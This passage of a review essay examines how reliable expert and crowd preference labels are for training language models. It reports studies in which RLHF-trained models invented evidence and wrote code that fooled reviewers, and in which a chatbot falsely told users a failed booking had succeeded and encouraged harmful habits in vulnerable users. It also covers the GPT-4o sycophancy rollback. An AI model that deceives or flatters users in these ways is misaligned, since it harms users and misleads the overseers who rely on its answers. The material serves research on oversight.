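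One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. Another is that they rationalised their choices, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. But the method may be at fault, because the model was small and most work on editing aims to insert facts, not standards of judgement. Kumar and colleagues had more success with Gemini 2.5 Pro on empathy, but their questions were narrower and their model was much more capable.

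### Texts that divide everyone

Experts sometimes fail because the question itself is flawed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Labellers answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy, rather than giving preferences. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts themselves, as did crowd workers and 13 language models.

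Five specialists with doctorates in political science, who worked or published on the topic, also labelled texts for two of the studies. They labelled 20 texts per study: the ten on which the language models had agreed most and the ten on which the models had agreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided models |
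|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The three researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

With two equally common answers, 60% is little better than chance. But the researchers picked the extremes, so these figures don't show how often specialists disagree about ordinary texts. The specialists did no better than the PhD students on either set, which suggests that careful reading mattered more here than specialist knowledge.

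The specialists' disagreement is hard to call error, because the written rules may have left the answer open. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on another of the 14 studies by giving the rules clearer definitions and adding guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had written the new rules and seen the texts before, so they may have shared an understanding that went beyond the wording. However, several recent language models, which were given only the written rules, also reached 0.54 to 0.64 in their agreement with the researchers.

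Clearer rules can increase agreement without improving the labels. If specialists had to answer "no" whenever a text was unclear, they would agree more often, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that the labels might then no longer measure what they were meant to measure. Preference labelling is more exposed to this problem than their tasks were, because "Which response is better?" is far vaguer than any rule they gave their specialists, and two experts may interpret it differently.

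### Near experts and deep experts

Experts also differ in how well they know a subject. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recruited five experts through Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. The experts judged long AI-written reports that answered research questions, mostly in computer science.

The researchers varied how closely each question matched the expert's knowledge. In the near-expert condition, four of the five experts sorted existing questions by distance from their own field, discarded those outside it and judged reports on five of the rest. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote five questions each on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Because four people took part in both conditions with the same degrees, this tests specialisation better than comparing two separate groups would,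 although the questions also changed.

In one task, the experts and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each marked passages that did not address the question. The researchers then took 20 questions on which the experts and the judge had differed most, and showed the experts 151 disagreements about relevance, along with any reasons the judge had given. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

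Experts in both conditions kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the AI judge's answer more often than deep experts, who tended instead to call the difference subjective. The reported p-value for the difference between the conditions is 0.004, but the test treats the 151 disagreements as independent. They came from only 20 questions and at most five people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

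Some reviewers may have been right to switch. Anyone reading a long report will miss some irrelevant paragraphs, and the AI judge's reasons may have pointed to real slips. Nobody established which answers were correct. Still, a near expert has less knowledge to check a plausible explanation against, which is a weakness when the explanation is wrong.

When the experts ranked whole reports, the AI judge's scores matched the near experts' rankings on 65.0% of pairs (39 of 60) and the deep experts' on 57.3% (43 of 75). Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges resemble near experts more, but with so few pairs the gap could easily be due to chance. On relevance, the AI judge agreed more often with the deep experts (54.7%, against 43.3% for the near experts). If the conclusion holds, developers should be careful about using near experts to check an AI judge, because the judge would look like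 a better substitute for deep experts than it is.

In the same project, agreement was also low when two experts ranked reports on randomly assigned questions. They agreed on 55.0% of pairs, if a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counts as a disagreement. The researchers say agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs receive half credit. But half credit could raise agreement to 77.5% at most, so the researchers presumably gave full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs.

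Agreement was also lower when the reports were closer in quality, falling from 73.1% for comparisons between a strong system and a weak one to 55.3% for comparisons between the two best systems. Expert labels are therefore least consistent on close comparisons, where a developer might most want an expert to decide.

### Work outside the labeller's field

Specialists' knowledge is useful only if they are given questions in their field. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that contractors rating Gemini's answers should no longer skip questions outside their knowledge. Engadget's source was a TechCrunch report based on internal guidelines.

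The earlier guidelines told contractors to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the task to someone better qualified.

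Google replied that its raters also give feedback on style and format, that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", and that the combined ratings help it measure how well its systems work. This reasonably justifies asking a non-specialist whether a table is readable. It is a weaker justification for asking them to rate the whole answer, because they can judge only its presentation. The notes could prevent this problem if Google excluded those ratings when it measured accuracy, but Google did not say in its statement what it did with them. Ratings can also influence a model without being used as training data, for example if a company uses them to decide which version to release.

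Many of GlobalLogic's "super raters", who refined AI responses, had master's degrees or doctorates, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which relays a WIRED report. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts in August 2025. The article does not mention the rule on skipping, so it is unclear whether Google kept it. A doctorate would have answered the contractor's objection only if it was in the subject of the prompt.

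### Proofs that few people can read

In mathematics, software can do part of the expert's job. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the results without such proofs could contain errors.

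Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. An author therefore cannot turn a persuasive but faulty argument in a manuscript into a proof that Lean accepts.

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement it proves is the one the manuscript claims to prove. Suppose a formal theorem says that every whole number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes. Lean would accept a proof because no such number exists, which makes the theorem true by default. Few readers would miss that contradiction, but a similar one could be hard to spot in a long chain of technical definitions. A human reader has to compare the formal statement with the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is new and worth knowing.

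The manuscripts without formal proofs are much harder for readers to check. The release includes work in number theory, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and in algebraic geometry, on a case of the Hodge conjecture. A professor in one of these fields may be only a near expert in the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist two weeks to check. That would be 400 weeks of work, or about eight years for one person, and no one person would have the expertise to do it all. A developer who wanted preference labels on such proofs could hire only from the few people able to follow each one, and might struggle to find a second reader to check the first reader's judgment.

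### What a credential leaves out

A pharmacy degree certifies that its holder learned pharmacology, but not how often they notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer, which is a different skill from working out the dose themselves. Nor does it reflect the conditions they review under, and even qualified evaluators have been misled when working under time limits.

A developer can measure the skill directly by giving labellers pairs with gold labels, under the same time limit and with the same tools as in the real work. The credential is still useful, because a short test is noisy. The standard way to combine the two is a weighted average:

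estimated accuracy = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true accuracy among people with the credential, and e is the standard deviation of a test score due to chance. Suppose pharmacists judge answers about medicines correctly 80% of the time on average, s is 8 percentage points, and one pharmacist scores 68% on 50 test pairs. Then e is about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, and w is about two thirds, so the test score counts about twice as much as the credential. The estimate of this pharmacist's true accuracy is 72%. With the same score on 200 pairs, w would be about 0.89 and the estimate about 69%.

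The test pairs must resemble the difficult part of the job. If they contain only obvious errors, nearly everyone will pass, including people who would accept a persuasive wrong answer. The pairs should also come from the labeller's assigned subjects.

This approach needs a correct answer, and there may not be one for questions such as how to lay out a slide deck or whether a business idea is promising. For those questions, a developer can check only whether an expert is consistent. Even for factual questions, someone has to write the gold labels. Credentials are a sensible starting point for choosing who writes them, provided that the experts work within their own field, have time to check their answers, and compare them with another specialist's.

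## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Most of the reviewers described so far judged whatever wrong answers a model happened to produce. RLHF can make their job harder, because it trains a model to produce more of what labellers reward. If the wrong answers that reviewers tend to accept become more common, reviewers will make more mistakes even if they are as skilled and careful as before.

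### Three quantities that can drift apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separated three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Correctness is whether a response is right according to a gold label.
- Human approval is whether a reviewer with limited time accepts the response as right.
- The training reward is the score that reinforcement learning raises, usually a reward model's estimate of human approval.

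Developers want correct answers, but determining whether an answer is correct can take several careful experts working without a time limit. Human approval is cheaper to measure but still too expensive to collect for every response during training, so developers train the model on a reward that predicts approval.

Higher approval can mean that the model is right more often, or only that reviewers accept more of its mistakes:

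approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half the responses are correct, and reviewers accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate), so they approve 60% of all responses. If training raises the share of correct responses to 65% and the acceptance rates stay the same, approval rises to 66%. Approval also rises to 66% if the share of correct responses stays at half but reviewers start accepting 52% of the wrong ones. A developer who tracks only approval can't tell these two outcomes apart.

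### Approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on reading and programming tasks. They used small models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters each, which developers have long since replaced.

In the reading task, a version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions about passages of roughly 3,800 words by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for and against such answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

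In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote solutions to problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

Wen and colleagues describe their reviewers as experts, but they selected people for experience with the kind of task. For reading, they hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For programming, they chose 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who had experience with Python. They dropped other candidates who were careless, cheated or did badly in a training round.

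Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own inputs. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
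|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

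About half the model's answers in the reading task were right. When exactly half are right, the formula for approval implies that a − f = 1 − 2E, where E is the error rate. The error rates therefore imply that reviewers accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training with the first reward model, and about 17 points less often afterward. Reversing the reviewers' verdicts after training would have made them more accurate. However, Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of the errors came from reviewers who were unsure about a correct answer.

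Most reviewers made more errors after the model was trained (71% and 76% in the two reading set-ups, and 90% in the programming task), so a few gullible reviewers do not explain the results. The programming result comes from only ten people and is just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Reviewers also put in as much effort as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

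### Invented evidence and programs that pass simple tests

The Llama model's answers contained invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions became more convincing. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Before training, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. After training, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including estimates that open access would add billions of dollars a year to national economies. Wen and colleagues classify these estimates as invented.

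A reviewer approved the answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." But a benefit to a national economy does not show that publishers would receive more money. The reviewer could have rejected the argument without knowing whether the figures were real, but apparently saw no need to question it because it included figures.

The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. Afterwards, it tended to stick to one answer and made subtler reasoning errors. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a reviewer who checked the quotation could be misled.

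Reviewers usually checked programs with a few simple tests they wrote. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, some wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but the reviewer caught the error only in the untrained model's program.

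The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, which are short named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. Reviewers who could not follow a program had to rely on their tests, and the model had learned to pass such tests. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

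Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong programs automatically, using a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore still miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

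### Would a better reward or a better reviewer have helped?

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people review their responses to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably make wrong answers more convincing. The reading result is hard to interpret because this training rewarded only the choice of answer. The explanations were generally unconvincing and reviewers often chose "not sure", which may account for some of the improvement. The programming result is easier to interpret because reviewers became both more confident and better at matching their confidence to the facts.

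The reward is a weaker point of the main programming experiment because it came from a rule rather than human labels. The researchers modelled the rule on human reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two reviewers and 0.49 between reviewers and the gold label. But a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. A reward model trained on many programmers' judgements might have picked up other signs of quality, such as clear code, and made the model less likely to write programs that are hard to follow.

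Reviewers also had too little time to read everything. Reading 3,800 words in three minutes requires more than 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. Reviewers could search for a few key phrases but could not check whether the passage as a whole supported the answer. The limit is fairly realistic, since many labelling projects also allow little time, but the false positive rates may not hold for careful reviewers.

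Wen and colleagues did not test whether greater expertise would help, which they name as a limitation. A professional programmer might try an unusual input that a student would not think of. But if a developer then trained the model on professionals' approval, it could learn which inputs they forget to try. Fewer errors would get past experts, but those that did would be harder for anyone else to find.

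### The reward model never saw the passage

While trying to build on the reading experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in its code, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The human reviewers had the passage, but the reward models scored each argument from only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. Without the passage, a reward model can't check whether a quotation is real, so it can reward only what sounds plausible.

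The code also cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, to fewer than 500 during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The language model being trained therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and could earn a higher reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

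They then repaired the version that used Arena votes by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The model now had the information it needed, and it earned a higher reward by being right more often.

Chandna and colleagues' results do not fully support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original failure. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its correctness no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the change in prompting must therefore explain part of the difference. They did not rerun the version trained on judgements of arguments. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how often reviewers would have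 accepted the repaired model's remaining errors.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers don't have time to check a long document against every answer. This is a reasonable defence of giving the reward model less information than it should have, though even a hurried reviewer can look up one quotation. It does not justify withholding most of the passage from the language model, a choice unrelated to the limits of human reviewers. The main text of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* explains neither choice. An appendix leaves the passage out of the reward model's listed inputs, but it does the same for the language model, so readers could easily have taken the omission for an abbreviation.

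The programming experiment has milder problems. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so despite its artificial reward, it remains the better evidence that training can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers.

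The reading experiment still shows that a model trained to score well with a judge that can't see the evidence can also mislead people who can see it, but it is poor evidence of how often normal RLHF has this effect. Even if careful experts had labelled every argument correctly, the reward model would still have had trouble learning from their labels, because it couldn't compare the arguments with the passage. An expert's label helps only if the reward model can detect what made the response right or wrong.

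### When the user is the reviewer

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had earlier demonstrated this for feedback from users rather than paid labellers, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

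In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell some of them that the booking had succeeded. Subject knowledge would not have exposed this lie, because even a travel agent without access to the booking record would discover it only after giving positive feedback.

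In another scenario, simulated users described a harmful habit they wanted to indulge, such as drug use. At first, all of them rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues reran the training with only 2% of users responding this way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, for example as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them to indulge the habit and gave everyone else sensible advice.

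Average approval can hide this behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose good advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of users, vulnerable or not, while harmful encouragement earns one from every vulnerable user and nobody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 80% approval. One that gives vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else good advice gets 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 100% = 80.4%. Over many conversations, training can reinforce the behaviour that earns the extra 0.4 percentage points, but a developer watching the average would probably dismiss the difference as noise.

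Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

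The users' reactions were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Paid labellers are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response and so can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general. This protection is weaker when labellers write the prompts themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did in 2022, because their prompts contain clues about who they are.

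### An update that users liked and some testers did not

OpenAI found in April 2025 that real users can reward the wrong behaviour too. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

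The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test of each change alone, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

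Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version appeared to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for model behaviour, not specialists in medicine or psychology. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

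There is limited evidence that a developer should trust a few experts over many users, because OpenAI does not report how often testers have a vague feeling that something is wrong with a model that turns out to be fine. If such false alarms are common, blocking a launch every time would also stop many good updates. OpenAI could sensibly have investigated the testers' concern, for example by checking whether the new model agreed more often with users who were wrong. It had no test for sycophancy in its launch process at the time and said it would add one.

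Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored their feedback and other signals over the weekend after the launch, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. A user may enjoy a single flattering reply, and a thumbs-up records only that first reaction. The pattern is easier to recognise after several days, or when many people compare their replies.

### Persuasion in newer models

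Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and newer studies have measured how well they persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political issues with 76,977 participants. Training some of the models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions in the prompt made models up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This is a warning for RLHF but not a direct test of it, because labellers who check facts would penalise some of the false claims.

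A team with some of the same researchers compared newer models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed British policy questions in writing with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the people included elite competitive debaters. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it changed participants' agreement with a policy by 4.1 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

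The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and send them as slowly. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is roughly one every 23 seconds. A labeller can check only a few of the claims in a response that dense, and a wrong one may easily be among those left unchecked.

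Participants also had trouble recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. But the participants' task was to hold a conversation, not to look for errors, so labellers with time to check would probably do better.

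These results do not show that persuasive models are usually wrong. A good explanation of a correct answer should also be persuasive. Policy questions have no verified correct answer, so changing someone's mind about one is not the same as misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others far less accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes other experiments in which AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

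Preference labels are reliable to the extent that reviewers accept correct responses more often than wrong ones. Suppose a new model raises reviewers' acceptance of correct answers from 70% to 85% and their acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 55%. Even if the model is right no more often than before, approval rises by 15 points, but reviewers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If acceptance of wrong answers had instead fallen to 25%, the new model's more persuasive explanations would have made the labels much more reliable. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure the two acceptance rates separately against gold labels.

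## Which labelling procedures help reviewers check correctness?

The same reviewer may accept a wrong answer under one labelling procedure and reject it under another. The developer decides who labels, how long they have, what they can look up and what question they are asked. Researchers have seldom tested these choices one at a time, so the evidence for several of them is indirect.

### Screening by credential or by test

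Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) screened labellers by subject for *Multimodal RewardBench*. They needed labels for responses to questions about images, and some of the questions were at college level, so they paid $250 an hour for experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects.

In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested crowd workers before letting them judge how well a reply to a worry about vaccines connected with an opinion the reader already held. To apply, workers needed Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, at least 2,500 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They worked through nine tutorial examples with feedback, then took a test of three easy questions and were disqualified if they got any wrong.

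Three questions are enough to keep out most people who guess. If each question has three options and a worker must get all three right, a guesser passes one time in 27. But a worker who gets 90% of such questions right fails 27% of the time. A developer can easily replace those workers on a crowd platform with plenty of applicants, but not when hiring from the few specialists in a field.

Stureborg and colleagues invited the top 8% of workers by tutorial score back for a second round, and agreement rose from 57.3% to 73.2%. They also raised pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, offered $100 bonuses to the best quarter of workers and sent regular feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from screening. The feedback may also have simply taught workers to choose as the researchers did.

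### Hidden questions with known answers

An entrance test measures people once, when they are trying to qualify, while hidden questions with gold labels keep measuring them during the job. What the hidden questions detect depends on which ones the developer chooses. Stureborg and colleagues made 5% of items attention checks that told the worker to select a particular option, so anyone who read the page would pass. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling quotes about vaccination, took its test questions from items on which people had already agreed strongly. Such questions catch workers who misunderstand the task, but not those who fall for a persuasive wrong answer.

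Suppose a developer hides ten pairs among a labeller's items, each containing a persuasive wrong answer. A careful labeller misses 20% of them and a gullible one misses 60%. Reviewing the work of anyone who misses four or more would catch about 95% of gullible labellers and wrongly flag about 12% of careful ones. If hidden pairs make up 5% of items, a labeller has to judge 200 items to see ten of them, so it makes sense to put more of them at the start.

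### Time, pay and access to sources

Paying labellers per item rewards speed. At $1 a pair, a labeller who skims each pair in two minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who spends six minutes checking each pair earns $10. Hourly pay removes this penalty but gives labellers no incentive to check. Wen and colleagues created one by paying reviewers more for correct verdicts. A developer can do the same only where gold labels exist, for example on the hidden questions.

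The chip company Nvidia told labellers for its preference dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) to search the internet when they were unsure whether a response was correct. But a labeller persuaded by a wrong answer feels sure, so this rule would not prompt a search. A stricter rule would have labellers look up the central claim of every response, even when they feel sure it is correct.

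Wang and colleagues did not measure how searching affected accuracy. The closest evidence comes from studies that differed in several ways. Chiang and colleagues' experts took the time to search and caught errors that Arena's voters had missed. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could also search, but they were hurried and overlooked most factual errors. Access to sources probably helps little unless labellers also have time to use them.

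### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Payment per item also gives workers a reason to hand the work to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share of answers affected may be different, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed it. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite two earlier estimates of how many workers use language models. One is 30–40% for writing tasks, and the other is 34% of Prolific participants, based on what they reported themselves.

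The most common warning signs of AI use were an AI-like style and a suspiciously fast answer, each mentioned by 63.6% of the 44 researchers. Only the second applies to preference labels, because the worker clicks instead of writing. Many researchers had tried to prevent AI use, mostly with warnings and attention checks. Some had disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can get around that by photographing the screen.

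Workers who secretly copy a chatbot's label may be more accurate than they would be on their own, particularly on questions of fact. But the developer then has AI feedback recorded as human judgement. Workers who consult the same chatbot also repeat its mistakes, and voting can't remove mistakes they share. Asking workers to explain their choices is a weak safeguard, because a chatbot can write the explanation too.

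### Letting labellers say that they can't tell

Wang and colleagues did not let labellers declare a tie, to discourage them from avoiding a choice. Labellers could skip a task they were unable to rate, or mark "Neither response is valid" if both responses were very bad. The guidelines illustrate the second option with a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 am or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

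Labellers had to choose one response from each pair, but on 22% of pairs their choices averaged out to about zero, and Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of training. Of the three to five labels for each pair, they also kept only the three most similar, and they dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Removing the dissenting labels necessarily raised kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. The filtering also helped their reward model, which scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 92.3% when they kept the widely split pairs and used every label. But if only one labeller out of five looked up the answer, the filter may remove that labeller's vote.

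Letting labellers answer "cannot tell" can raise the share of labels that are correct. Suppose a labeller judges 100 pairs of responses. On 60 pairs, the labeller knows enough to be right 95% of the time. On the other 40, the wrong answers are persuasive and the labeller is right only 35% of the time. If the labeller must choose on every pair, 71 of the 100 labels are correct. If the labeller answers "cannot tell" on 30 of the difficult pairs, about 60 of the remaining 70 labels are correct, or 86%, and the developer can send the 30 to someone who knows the subject. The option doesn't help with pairs where the labeller is confident but wrong.

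### Comparing two responses or scoring one

Developers often collect preferences instead of scores because they believe people find comparing easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The responses came from 720 pairs in Anthropic's 2022 data. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. The researchers found no evidence that comparison gave better data.

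Stureborg and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to one method or the other and reached the opposite conclusion. The two studies are easier to reconcile when both results are expressed as a choice of winner, with ties allowed.

| Study | Measure | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Agreement | 59% | 54% |
| | Kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | Agreement | 57.3% | 44.2% |
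| | Kappa (estimate) | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The estimated kappas assume that each response in a pair won equally often. Comparison did slightly better in the first study and clearly better in the second. One possible reason is that the vaccine workers were asked to judge a single quality, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Scoring also produced more ties than comparison in the vaccine study (19.5% against 8.5%). Wang and colleagues also found that scoring lost detail. Their labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

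However, a finer distinction isn't necessarily more accurate, because a labeller may break a tie on style. Both experiments measured agreement, and neither had gold labels. The format also changes what people choose, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers picked the same winner under both methods only 60% of the time. Comparison has another drawback for checking facts, because labellers can't use a preference to record that both responses are wrong.

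### Correctness first, then preference

Yasunaga and colleagues combined the two formats. For open-ended prompts, three labellers each judged whether each response in a pair was correct and which was better. A majority vote decided whether each response was correct. If only one was, it was recorded in the collection as the winner. If both were correct or both were wrong, the labellers' preference decided the winner.

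Under this rule, a labeller who knows that an answer is wrong can't choose it for its style. The rule often matters, because in 623 of the 1,277 pairs that Yasunaga and colleagues kept from these prompts, one response was correct and the other was wrong.

The wording of the question also mattered in their pilot tests. Some labellers had marked responses down over points they could not check from the picture, such as whether a puddle on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told labellers to look for major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. If labellers erred independently and equally often, each labeller's accuracy would have risen from about 85% to about 91%. Some of the rise may only reflect a more lenient standard, since labellers now ignored small faults.

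For questions on mathematics and specialist subjects, the researchers already knew the final answers, so experts checked the reasoning behind correct answers. The experts found flaws in so many that the researchers discarded about 40% of the examples, all of which would have passed a check of the final answer alone.

The pilots did not compare this procedure with a plain preference question, so their results don't measure how many errors it prevents. It also depends on labellers' knowledge, because someone who believes a wrong answer will mark it correct. A developer can weaken the procedure with other instructions. Wang and colleagues' labellers also rated correctness before choosing, but their guidelines ranked following the prompt's instructions above correctness, so a wrong answer in the requested format could beat a right one that ignored the format.

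### What labellers say about their choices

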